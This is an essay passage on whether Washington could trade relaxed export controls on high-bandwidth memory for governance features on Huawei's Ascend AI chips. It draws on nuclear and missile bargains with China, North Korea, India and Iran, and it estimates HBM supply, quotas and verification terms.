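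Earlier research on economic inducements supports this distinction. *The Logic of Positive Engagement* (Nincic 2006) reports that non-durable goods keep their value as inducements longest, because the recipient continually needs more, while machinery that lets the recipient build the same industry at home has the least lasting effect. *The Value of Economic Incentives in International Politics* (Crumm 1995) also found that an inducement is worth more when the recipient has few alternatives. China continually needs more foreign HBM and has few alternatives to it today, but foreign HBM will be worth less as an inducement as CXMT's own product improves.

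Beijing would probably prefer the machines because it dislikes relying on supplies that Washington can cut off. But the supplies would be useful for enforcing a deal because Beijing would rely on them. So the offers Beijing finds most attractive will often give it the least reason to keep its word afterwards.

A bargain also depends on how quickly each side can back out. The Commerce Department could revoke an export licence in a day, but Huawei can't remove a circuit from chips it has already made, so a feature in the silicon remains until that generation goes out of use. How firmly this would bind Beijing depends on the feature. Chinese operators could end location reports almost immediately by blocking the replies at the data centre's network connection. Removing a built-in ceiling on training runs would be much harder. China also couldn't take back what earlier reports had revealed or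 recover the time Huawei had spent on the redesign.

Beijing would also have the Iran nuclear deal in mind. Davenport writes in *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2025) that the Trump administration withdrew from the deal in 2018 although Iran was complying, which made American promises to lift sanctions less credible. Sanctions relief had also brought Iran less economic benefit than it expected. A chip licence carries a similar risk because it only permits a sale, and Samsung or SK Hynix might prefer other customers.

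### How much risk of an American reversal could Beijing accept?

The numbers in this example are invented. Huawei builds the agreed features into one generation of Ascend chips, which stays in use for three years. The redesign and the lost secrecy cost China 6 units, all at the start, and China can't recover them. In return, the United States allows sales of memory worth 4 units a year to China. Before each year's delivery there is a chance r that Washington cancels the deal for good. China's expected net gain is

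4 × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³] − 6

| Chance of cancellation each year | China's expected net gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.1 |
| 40% | −1.3 |

China breaks even on the deal if the chance of cancellation is about 31% a year. Above that, Beijing should refuse, even though the deal would return twice its cost if Washington kept its word. At 31% a year, the deal has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting the full three years, so Beijing could sensibly sign a deal that it expected to end early.

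A cancellation might also leave China worse off than if it had never signed, perhaps because Huawei had ordered less from Chinese memory makers while it could buy from Korea. If that damage came to 2 units, the break-even chance would fall to about 24%.

The timing of China's concessions matters more than either figure. Suppose China could make its 6 units of concessions in three instalments of 2, each after that year's memory had arrived. It would then be 2 units ahead in every year the deal lasted, and a high risk of cancellation would no longer be a reason to refuse. Washington would bear the risk instead, but only for one year's memory at a time. A hardware redesign is hard to split into instalments, but reporting is easier because China could begin with a few data centres and add more as the memory arrived.

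### When inducements have worked better than threats

*The trouble with carrots* (Drezner, 1999) gives several reasons why governments rarely offer inducements to their adversaries. The sender may be unable to observe whether the recipient has kept its promise, nobody can enforce the agreement, and one side usually has to deliver first. If an inducement works, the sender has to provide it, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out. An adversary may also use the benefit against the sender in a later dispute. Drezner therefore expects a government to offer an adversary something only after coercion has failed. Washington has tried chip controls for four years, and Huawei's output is still rising, so the time for an offer may be closer than it seems from the politics.

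Much of the evidence on whether such offers succeed comes from attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) compares policies towards states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012. Offers of enduring cooperation were the most effective at getting states to cut back their programmes, while coercion carried the greatest risk of speeding them up. Petrovics suggests that the choice of policy is itself a signal, with an offer of cooperation making the sender look less dangerous and coercion giving the target another reason to want a deterrent.

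Bekaj (2025), in *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, puts the success rate of sanctions alone at 20–30%. He recommends combining sanctions with inducements and keeping the option to reimpose sanctions. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Positive Inducements in International Statecraft*, a review of case studies and other research, concludes that inducements work better than sanctions and that combining the two works best.

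*Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation*, a volume edited by Solingen (2012), contains conflicting views on the right mix of outside pressure and rewards. It draws mainly on Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea, and examines which groups inside a country gain or lose from each. In an IGCC interview about the book, also titled *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation* (2012), Solingen said that inward-looking autocracies are the most frequent targets of sanctions and inducements, and also the most resistant to them. China fits this pattern only partly. It is an autocracy that wants a self-reliant chip industry, but it also trades with most of the world, and its internet companies would gain from more computing power.

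These findings transfer poorly to China in other ways. Many of the targets were much weaker than China, and several had broken nuclear commitments, while China has never promised to put governance features in its chips. Governments also choose when to make an offer. If they tend to do so when they expect the target to accept, the record will make inducements look more effective than they are.

A common objection to inducements is that they reward bad behaviour. Nincic links this to moral hazard, in which rewarding misconduct encourages more of it, and to the memory of appeasement. The objection doesn't quite fit Chinese chips, since making an accelerator without governance features breaks no international rule. Bluffing is a stronger concern. *Economic Rewards versus Economic Sanctions in International Relations*, a study using game theory, shows that a target may bluff to extort a larger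 reward. Beijing could exaggerate its fear of governance features to get more for accepting them, and American officials would struggle to detect this, since they can't tell how much of the H20 alarm was sincere. But threats can lead to bluffing too, and the study finds that rewards can still be the better choice when information is incomplete.

### Five tests for an offer

How long a promise lasts depends partly on who can break it. Drezner expects inducements to work best between democracies, because voters can punish leaders who break promises and divided powers make policy harder to reverse. An export licence has little of that protection, since the executive branch can grant and withdraw it without a vote in Congress. A promise written into law would be harder to undo, but passing the law would be much harder than issuing a licence.

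In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can lead adversaries to sign agreements. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored deals, and states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Her argument is mainly about how states reach agreements, so it is less reassuring about whether an agreement would survive a change of president.

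An offer to China can be judged by five tests:

| Test | What matters |
|---|---|
| Value to Beijing | How far the offer raises D above N for China, given what Chinese companies can already make or buy |
| Cost to Washington | How much the offer would help Huawei and the Chinese military even if Beijing complied |
| Reversibility | How quickly each side could withdraw what it had given, and whether the other could withdraw as fast |
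| Ease of checking | Whether both sides could confirm compliance without exposing unrelated secrets |
| Political durability | Whether the promise would survive a new president, a hostile Congress or a change of policy in Beijing |

Strength on one test can't always make up for weakness on another. If neither side can check compliance, p is close to zero, and even a very valuable offer gives Beijing little reason to keep its side of the deal.

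## Have bargains of technology for safeguards worked before?

Governments have traded technology for inspections since the 1960s, and several of these trades were with China. Most of the trades gave each side part of what it wanted. The United States got China to stop helping Iran's nuclear programme and to stop selling complete ballistic missiles above an agreed size, but this took nearly twenty years, and American officials never gained much ability to check whether China complied.

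### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American offer of 1967

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offers states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. In return, they promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply safeguards to their nuclear material. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, including China, may keep their weapons and need not accept inspection.

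American officials considered the treaty's article on safeguards a "key element" of the effort and took a long time to negotiate it, according to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Allies such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not American companies. On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to put American nuclear plants, except those with direct national security significance, under the same safeguards. President Jimmy Carter sent the resulting agreement to the Senate a decade later, noting that the treaty did not require the United States to accept any inspections. He saw the decision to accept them anyway as evidence that safeguards put nobody at a commercial disadvantage.

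West Germany and Japan joined the treaty, though the offer was only one of several reasons. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary agreements of this kind. The American and British texts come close to what Johnson had promised, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), while the other three are narrower. All five give inspectors far less access than they have in a country without nuclear weapons. China's agreement, in force since 1989, covers only plants on a list that China supplies.

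A similar offer for chips would put governance features in American commercial data centres and exempt military ones. It would address Beijing's frequent complaint about unequal treatment. Beijing would learn very little about American military AI from it.

### Reactors for China

China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and in the early 1980s it was directly helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. It also wanted foreign power reactors. American law requires a cooperation agreement before companies can export reactors, so China and the United States began negotiating one in 1981. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* recounts the history of that agreement, which has a lot in common with what a chip bargain would involve.

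The United States offered reactors, components and fuel. In return, China was to use them only for peaceful purposes, seek American consent before reprocessing or enriching the fuel, and stop helping other countries develop nuclear weapons. Checking compliance was the hardest part. The United States wanted IAEA safeguards on everything it supplied, but Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, told President Reagan that the Chinese had "adamantly refused". The agreement signed in July 1985 states that bilateral safeguards "are not required" between two nuclear-weapon states. It provides instead for information exchanges and for visits, which a later memorandum made annual. If the visitors found a discrepancy, the governments would consult.

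China's promises not to help other countries develop nuclear weapons were loose. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said that China did not give such help, but he did not rule it out for the future. Vice Premier Li Peng extended the promise to the future a year later. Representative Edward Markey complained that, for much of the rest, the American ambassador had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy and Chinese officials had reportedly nodded.

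Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but barred exports until the president certified, among other things, that the visits would be an effective check and that China had given more detail on its non-proliferation policies. Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made that certification, because Chinese organisations were still in contact with Pakistan's weapons programme. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress added further conditions.

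Progress came only when both presidents wanted a successful summit. In May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear plants that lacked safeguards, and in September 1997 it issued export regulations. The next month, just before President Jiang Zemin's state visit to Washington, it joined a committee of nuclear exporters and promised in a confidential letter to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. It also cancelled a uranium conversion plant for Iran and suspended the sale of two power reactors. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, and the agreement took effect that March, almost 13 years after Reagan sent it to Congress.

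China seems to have kept its promise on Iran, but its record on Pakistan was worse. The Congressional Research Service reviewed public American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 and found no nuclear cooperation between China and Iran. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, cites a CIA report that China was the "principal supplier" to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, after the May promise. As late as 2003 the CIA could not rule out continued contacts.

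The United States was also slow to deliver its side. Officials held up 16 applications to export nuclear technology because the two governments disagreed about assurances that China would not pass it on. They settled the dispute only in 2003. In 2007, 22 years after the agreement, Westinghouse signed the first big contract, for four reactors at an announced price of $8 billion. It also had to hand over its design so that Chinese companies could eventually build the reactors themselves. By 2015 those companies had developed a larger version and were planning to export it.

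This long delay probably helped the United States. Because it had delivered nothing, it still had the whole reward to offer in 1997, when Jiang wanted a summit. Once Westinghouse had transferred the design, the United States had much less to withhold. The wording also mattered. China would not accept American "safeguards" but did accept American "visits" to the same equipment, and its negotiators might likewise prefer a different word for "inspection" in a chip agreement.

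### Missiles, sanctions and satellite launches

Missiles are a closer match to chips than reactors are. China designed and built its own missiles, so the United States could not attach conditions to selling them to China and had to offer something else. Medeiros (2002) traces the bargaining from 1987 to 2001 in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, using interviews with officials from both countries.

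Most of the argument was about the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines from 1987. Its members restrict exports of missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. China did not help write the guidelines and considered them discriminatory.

The first trade involving satellites came in 1988, after American officials discovered that China had sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles with a range of 2,650 kilometres. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci told Deng Xiaoping that Washington would let Chinese rockets launch American satellites, and Deng gave a vague assurance of restraint. Carlucci failed to find out what the Chinese meant by an "intermediate-range" missile. Chinese companies were by then trying to sell two newer models, the M-9, with a range of 600 kilometres, and the shorter-range M-11. The Americans hoped that launch fees would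 replace missile revenue, but a launch brought in $15 million to $30 million, while the Saudi sale had reportedly netted nearly $3 billion, or the fees from at least 100 launches.

#### The pledge of 1991–92

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for supplying M-11 missile technology to Pakistan. It also blocked sales of fast computers and new licences for satellite exports. Secretary of State James Baker flew to Beijing that November and announced that China intended to adhere to the missile guidelines, but the Chinese foreign ministry said that China "may consider observing" them. The United States insisted on a letter, received it in February 1992, and then lifted the sanctions.

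Baker told Congress that the promise covered both the M-9 and the M-11. Years later he conceded to Medeiros that it probably had not covered the M-11. China advertised that missile's range as 290 kilometres, 10 kilometres below the limit.

For most of 1992 China appeared to comply. It cancelled a sale of M-9s to Syria and held back the M-11s that Pakistan had ordered. Then in September President Bush, who was well behind in the polls, approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Beijing regarded this as a breach of America's 1982 promise to limit arms sales to the island. In November, according to the former CIA official Gordon Oehler, China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan. Medeiros thinks this was probably retaliation. Beijing denied any delivery. The CIA believed complete missiles had arrived, but the State Department decided it could prove only a transfer of components. Washington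 imposed sanctions again in August 1993.

Each government thought the other had cheated first, but they had different agreements in mind. The missile pledge did not mention Taiwan. A chip bargain could fail in the same way if China switched off location reports because of an arms sale unrelated to chips.

#### The pledge of 1994

The Clinton administration soon offered to waive the new sanctions in exchange for a firmer promise, but China would not resume talks until Clinton approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted communications satellites from the sanctions. China settled only after he stopped tying its trade status to human rights. In October 1994 it promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

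The phrase "inherently capable" meant that the two sides would judge a missile by the energy it could generate rather than the range its manufacturer advertised, so the M-11 now fell under the ban. An agreement on AI chips would need a similar rule, because a company can lower a chip's stated performance in software without changing what the hardware can do.

Chinese companies then turned from selling whole missiles to selling the means of making them. They sold Iran machine tools, special steel and guidance parts, and helped Pakistan build a missile factory near Rawalpindi. When American officials protested in 1995, China said for the first time that its promise did not cover the annex to the guidelines, which lists the controlled equipment and materials.

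#### The pledge of 2000

In 1998 Washington proposed a larger exchange. It would support Chinese membership of the missile regime, allow more satellite launches and issue a standing waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions on those launches. In return, China would adopt full export controls and stop helping missile programmes in Iran, Pakistan and other countries. Beijing refused. Medeiros argues that missile exports had by then become a political matter for Chinese leaders, tied to Taiwan and relations with Washington, and that more launch business could not settle it.

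Political concessions worked better. In 1997, after shipping about 150 of the 400 anti-ship cruise missiles that Iran had ordered, China agreed to cancel the rest, although the guidelines did not cover them. In exchange, among other things, American officials said publicly that they did not support independence for Taiwan. Clinton repeated this in person at the Beijing summit in June 1998, and China promised to prevent exports that could help Pakistani or Indian ballistic missiles. But by late 1998 Chinese companies were increasing their help to Pakistan, according to Gary Samore, who handled the issue at the White House. Relations got much worse in May 1999, when NATO aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing froze all talks on arms control.

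The last pledge came in November 2000, when China declared that it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish a list of controlled missile technology "at an early date", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*. In return, the United States agreed to lift sanctions on Chinese organisations suspected of earlier transfers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Analysis of Missile Control Agreement between China and the U.S* (2007). China published the list 21 months later, in August 2002. By then, Kan notes, the United States had imposed new sanctions and the two presidents were preparing for another summit.

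The Congressional Research Service (2026) concluded this May, based on American government reports and statements, that China had significantly curtailed its nuclear and missile transfers in the 1990s. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Service also found that the Chinese government no longer transfers complete missile systems but that Chinese entities still supply sensitive goods. American requests that China stop missile-related transfers were unresolved in 2023. The State Department's compliance reports for 2024 and 2025 no longer mention the subject.

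#### What the missile pledges lacked

None of these missile pledges provided for inspection. American officials relied on evidence from satellites and intelligence sources, which was often too vague to settle an argument and was sometimes wrong. In the summer of 1993 the CIA believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which spent about three weeks at sea before docking in Saudi Arabia. American, Chinese and Saudi inspectors searched the cargo together and found none of the suspected chemicals. Washington did not apologise or pay compensation, and Chinese media were still bringing up the incident in 2001.

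Chip checks would also raise false alarms, for instance when a congested network delayed a chip's reply. The other government would then have to decide whether to make an accusation. The joint search of the Yinhe settled the facts, but it would have done less damage if the two sides had agreed on the procedure beforehand.

Medeiros still credits American policy with much of the change in Chinese behaviour, and he does so again in his later book, according to the summary in the Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*. He finds that American policy worked much better on nuclear exports than on missiles, partly because Chinese officials came to accept the idea behind the nuclear treaty but never accepted the missile guidelines. Gill and Medeiros point out in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that the nuclear treaty was one of three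 arms control treaties that China signed from 1992 onwards after criticising them for years.

China would probably have shown some of this restraint anyway. The market for Chinese weapons shrank after the Iran–Iraq war ended and cheap Russian arms became available, and the Chinese army's trading companies found hotels and property less trouble than selling arms. The gain from cheating (T, in the terms used earlier) was therefore falling while Washington was offering inducements to reduce the cheating, so the record makes the inducements look more effective than they were. With AI chips, T is more likely to rise, since computing power is becoming more valuable to both countries.

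Much of what Washington gave was also relief from penalties it had recently imposed, and relaxing chip controls would be the same kind of concession. Such relief costs the country that imposed the penalties little money, but a target that has seen several rounds of sanctions imposed and lifted may reasonably expect another round.

### North Korea, India and Iran

Three later bargains with other countries followed the pattern of the Non-Proliferation Treaty more closely, with IAEA inspectors doing the checking.

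| Bargain | Offer | Obligation | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 (the Agreed Framework) | Two power reactors, and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready | Freeze and later dismantle its plutonium plants | Inspectors at the frozen sites | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
| India, 2005–08 | Civil nuclear trade, although India had never joined the treaty | Put civilian plants, including 14 of 22 reactors, under safeguards | Inspectors at the listed plants | Still in force |
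| Iran, 2015 | Relief from nuclear sanctions | Limits on uranium enrichment and stocks | Inspectors, with continuous monitoring at key sites | United States left in 2018; Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |

Both sides fell short of their commitments in North Korea. The reactors were years behind schedule and fuel oil often arrived late, while the North Koreans were secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The freeze on the plutonium plants still held for eight years. North Korea cheated where the inspectors weren't looking, and China could do the same if an agreement covered only declared data centres and it could build undeclared ones.

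India kept its promises largely because they left its weapons programme alone. Eight reactors and all its military plants stayed outside the inspections. Critics thought this rewarded a country for staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American companies did not get the reactor sales they had hoped for, mainly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. But the deal brought inspectors into plants they could not previously enter. It is probably the best precedent for putting governance features on some Chinese chips but not others.

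In the Iranian case, Washington was the first to stop keeping its side of the deal, even though the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was within the limits. Good verification can reassure a government that wants an agreement to survive, but it can't do much to stop one that has decided to leave.

### How far the comparison with chips goes

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they monitor. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that amount doesn't change much over decades. A count of AI chips shows how much computing a country could do, but not what it is doing. A limit on the size of training runs also becomes looser over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. And anyone who has trained a forbidden model can copy it to another data centre in hours, which nobody can do with enriched uranium.

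A chip deal would also have much less to offer China, which already makes its own AI chips, than the nuclear treaty offered countries that could not easily build reactors alone. The missile pledges are a closer precedent in this respect, because China made its own missiles too and still accepted limits in exchange for other things. But those limits applied only to what China sold abroad. China never promised to restrict its own missile force or let foreigners inspect it, and its agreement with the IAEA lets it choose which civilian nuclear plants to list for inspection. China's record therefore gives fairly good support for a deal on exported Ascend chips, some support for one on commercial data centres, and none for foreign checks on Chinese military computing.

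AI also has no inspectorate comparable to the IAEA, which dates from 1957 and had more than a decade of experience when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Britain set up a centre to examine Huawei's telecoms equipment, but it answered to one government and covered one company.

Many designers of AI agreements know this and still borrow from the nuclear model. Most of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared use on-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations, which is roughly equivalent to nuclear accounting. Advanced chips are physical goods made in a few factories, so inspectors could count them even if they couldn't tell what the chips were computing. Aarne and Petrie would rely on signed workload reports to show what the chips were computing, and there is no equivalent of these reports for uranium.

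The older bargains also suggest that an agreement can begin without a perfect threshold or a large agency. Missile negotiators faced a dual-use problem too, because a rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead. They agreed on a threshold for range and payload and later tightened it. The United States and China ran their reactor agreement with annual visits between the two governments. But they took 13 years to put that agreement into effect, and a Huawei chip is out of date in two or three years.

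## What would relaxing the controls on high-bandwidth memory buy?

Washington could deliver high-bandwidth memory (HBM) much sooner than it delivered reactors, since Samsung and SK Hynix already make it and Huawei already builds chips around it. Chinese officials have also asked for it. The offer's value depends on how many extra accelerators Huawei could make with the memory. An inspector's ability to tell where the memory went would determine whether the offer could secure any governance features.

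### Why memory holds Huawei back

HBM begins as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. As Epoch AI describes the process, manufacturers etch vertical holes through the silicon, fill them with copper and grind the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. They cut the wafers into dies, stack eight or twelve of these and join the layers with tiny solder bumps. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks beside the logic die.

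Every layer adds a chance of ruining the stack. If each one had a 97% chance of bonding cleanly, 78% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 69% of twelve-layer ones. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) puts CXMT's yield for eight-layer HBM3 at roughly 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking and packaging, so CXMT gets about a quarter of the working stacks that a perfect factory would.

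The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of HBM and an Ascend 950DT needs four, and the logic dies are little use without them. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis calculated that Chinese factories could supply enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but enough HBM for only about 300,000.

Slow memory also makes each chip less useful. To generate text, an accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory over and over. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT share the same logic die, but the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT has 4. If the weights took up 80 gigabytes and the chip reread all of them for each word, the 950PR could generate at most 20 words a second for one user, and the 950DT at most 50. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to that in phones. Huawei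 designed it for the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the user's prompt and bandwidth matters less.

SemiAnalysis had thought such memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei is using it in about half of its 2026 Ascend chips. An offer of HBM would therefore give Washington no direct leverage over about half of the chips it wants to check.

### The American rule and the Chinese request

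The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted HBM on 2 December 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) justifies the restriction by HBM's importance for advanced AI, which could be used for military intelligence, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Companies need a licence to send China any HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of 100 square millimetres that moved 400 gigabytes a second would have a density of 4, so it would need a licence. The rule also covers foreign-made HBM that depends on American technology, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). This lets Washington restrict sales by Samsung and SK Hynix.

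BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* is a narrow exception for memory with a density below 3.3. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it to the packaging plant without using a distributor. Unless the plant belongs to a company from the United States or certain partner countries, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the memory stacks inside them. If the count is off by more than 1%, shipments stop until the seller has resolved or reported the discrepancy. Huawei can't use the exception, because its Ascend chips are too powerful and it has been on the Commerce Department's list of restricted companies since 2019. But the exception's conditions would be a useful starting point for a bargain.

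BIS has not relaxed the threshold since. Its November 2026 rule excludes HBM from the new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also gives foreign chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip is not restricted.

Chinese officials asked for relief from these controls in August 2025, and SemiAnalysis thought it significant that they did not also ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC's factories. An insider told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls "would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC" (quoted in Semafor, *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks*, 2025). Chinese memory has improved in the sixteen months since, so Beijing may now want this relief less.

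### How much HBM does China have?

SemiAnalysis counted 13 million foreign memory stacks that Chinese firms had obtained, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. SemiAnalysis expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million but assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, and estimates that at the start of 2026 Huawei still had enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Its estimate of 430,000 for 2026 also relies on memory smuggled in 2025. Epoch infers this smuggling from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative.

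Estimates of Chinese production roughly agree on the number of chips but not on the number of stacks. SemiAnalysis forecast about 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects CXMT and XMC to supply enough for 240,000 950DTs. Those chips would contain fewer than 1 million stacks, about half SemiAnalysis's figure, because each 950DT needs half as many stacks as a 910C, though each stack holds more data.

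Reports disagree about whether CXMT is already making HBM3E, a more advanced type. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes production in small quantities. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) described production in late October as still planned, with yields so far of 20% to 30%. The two reports may differ only over when trial runs count as production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume.

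Huawei sells the 950DT with Huawei-branded memory, and the market research firm TrendForce notes that Huawei has not disclosed where or how the memory is made. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to produce a custom design faster than the industry standard. If Downing is right, though, either Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is too high or some of the memory comes from a source that outsiders haven't identified.

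American negotiators would be at a disadvantage because Beijing can find out how much HBM Huawei has and who made it. Washington would have to rely on estimates that could easily be wrong by half when deciding what to ask for in return for relaxing the controls. Negotiators could ask Huawei to declare its memory sources before the first shipment, but Huawei would probably be reluctant to name its smugglers.

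### From stacks to accelerators

Suppose Washington licensed 4 million stacks a year of HBM2E, the older type that makes up most of Huawei's stockpile. Each 910C takes eight, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, so Huawei would get

4,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 400,000 extra chips.

Epoch AI's production figures imply that a 910C has about 79% of the computing power of an H100. The extra chips would therefore equal about 316,000 H100s, or 1.4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is producing in 2026.

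Each stack of newer memory supports more computing power. A 950DT provides about half the computing power of an H100 but needs only four stacks, which must be HBM3 or better. The table uses an 80% packaging yield for both chips.

| Stacks a year | Extra chips | Equivalent in H100s | Compared with Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million HBM2E | 200,000 910Cs | 158,000 | 0.7% |
| 4 million HBM2E | 400,000 910Cs | 316,000 | 1.4% |
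| 4 million HBM3 | 800,000 950DTs | 404,000 | 1.8% |
| 10 million HBM3 | 2,000,000 950DTs | 1,010,000 | 4.4% |

Nvidia's output is only a rough stand-in for American computing power. In 2025 SemiAnalysis put the American share of the world's deployed computing power at more than 70%. If 70% of Nvidia's 2026 chips stayed under American control, the quotas would be about 1.0%, 2.0%, 2.5% and 6.3% of the American total. Counting the accelerators that Google and others make for themselves would lower these percentages.

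The same quotas look much larger relative to Huawei's own output. Four million HBM3 stacks would raise Huawei's 2026 total by almost half, from the equivalent of 880,000 H100s to nearly 1.3 million. If the controls were dropped altogether, Huawei might make the 5 million 910Cs that SemiAnalysis thought possible, which would need about 40 million stacks and equal some 17% of Nvidia's output.

### What the memory shortage does to the price

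When the controls began, The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* pointed out that American buyers would benefit, because Nvidia, AMD and others could buy the memory that China couldn't. That benefit has grown. Wang and colleagues estimate that global DRAM supply will fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more than 10% in 2027, and that the shortage could last through 2028. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip, according to Epoch AI.

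Stacks sent to Huawei would also provide less computing power than they would in American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. If Nvidia would otherwise have bought those 4 million HBM3 stacks, Huawei would gain the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s and Nvidia's customers would lose the equivalent of about 1.1 million, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's 2026 output. Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 9 by 2028, as Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's.

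Selling HBM2E to China would affect American buyers less than selling newer memory, since Nvidia's current chips don't use HBM2E. Making it would still take up DRAM wafers and factory time that Samsung could use for newer memory.

The shortage also makes it less certain that a licence would lead to deliveries. Samsung sold so much HBM to China in 2024 because it was struggling to win orders from Western chip designers, as SemiAnalysis explains. Korean companies now have plenty of other customers. Washington might have to persuade them to reserve stacks for Huawei while American companies are asking for the same factory capacity. Beijing could reasonably insist on a guaranteed quantity.

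### Terms, checks and leaks

The simplest term is an annual quota. Three companies make almost all of the world's HBM, so officials could count the licensed stacks as they left the factory. They would have more trouble counting stacks that reached China by other routes. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries in third countries that ship partly assembled modules to China, where companies remove the HBM and put it on Chinese accelerators. A legal trade could make this smuggling harder to spot. Today an inspector who finds recent Samsung memory in a new Ascend chip has good reason to suspect it was smuggled, but under a quota the memory might be legal.

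Serial numbers would help with this. The manufacturer could record the serial number of every stack it sold under the quota, and each finished accelerator could report the numbers of its own stacks in its attestation. An inspector could then compare the two lists and ask for an explanation of any stack that was sold but did not appear in a declared chip.

Washington could also license only older generations of HBM. Officials could easily confirm the type before shipment, and Huawei could not use HBM2E in a 950DT because the stacks have too little capacity and bandwidth. But Huawei would then be adding governance features to the 910C, which it is already replacing, and Beijing would probably hold out for HBM3. A compromise might start with HBM2E and add HBM3 once Huawei had a chip with working governance features.

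A third term would let the memory go only to packaging lines that install the agreed features. Packaging is a good place to check because the memory and logic die come together there. Inspectors could count stacks going in and finished chips coming out, much as the existing exception requires. With 4 million stacks, the exception's 1% tolerance would allow 40,000 to go missing, enough for 5,000 910Cs if all of them worked.

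Failed packages are a bigger gap. At a packaging yield of 80%, 800,000 of the 4 million stacks would end up in chips that didn't work. Some of that memory would be undamaged, and Chinese companies evidently know how to recover it. If Huawei could reuse half of the 800,000, it could make about 40,000 more 910Cs with no governance features. So inspectors would have to count the rejects and watch the plant destroy them.

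Washington could release the memory in monthly tranches, sending each one only after inspectors had accounted for the last. A quota of 4 million stacks is about 330,000 a month. If Huawei never held more than two months' supply, it could take enough for at most about 67,000 910Cs before shipments stopped. The agreement should not include a long notice period, however, because a company can move a lot of memory quickly when everyone knows the sales are about to end. Samsung moved 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone.

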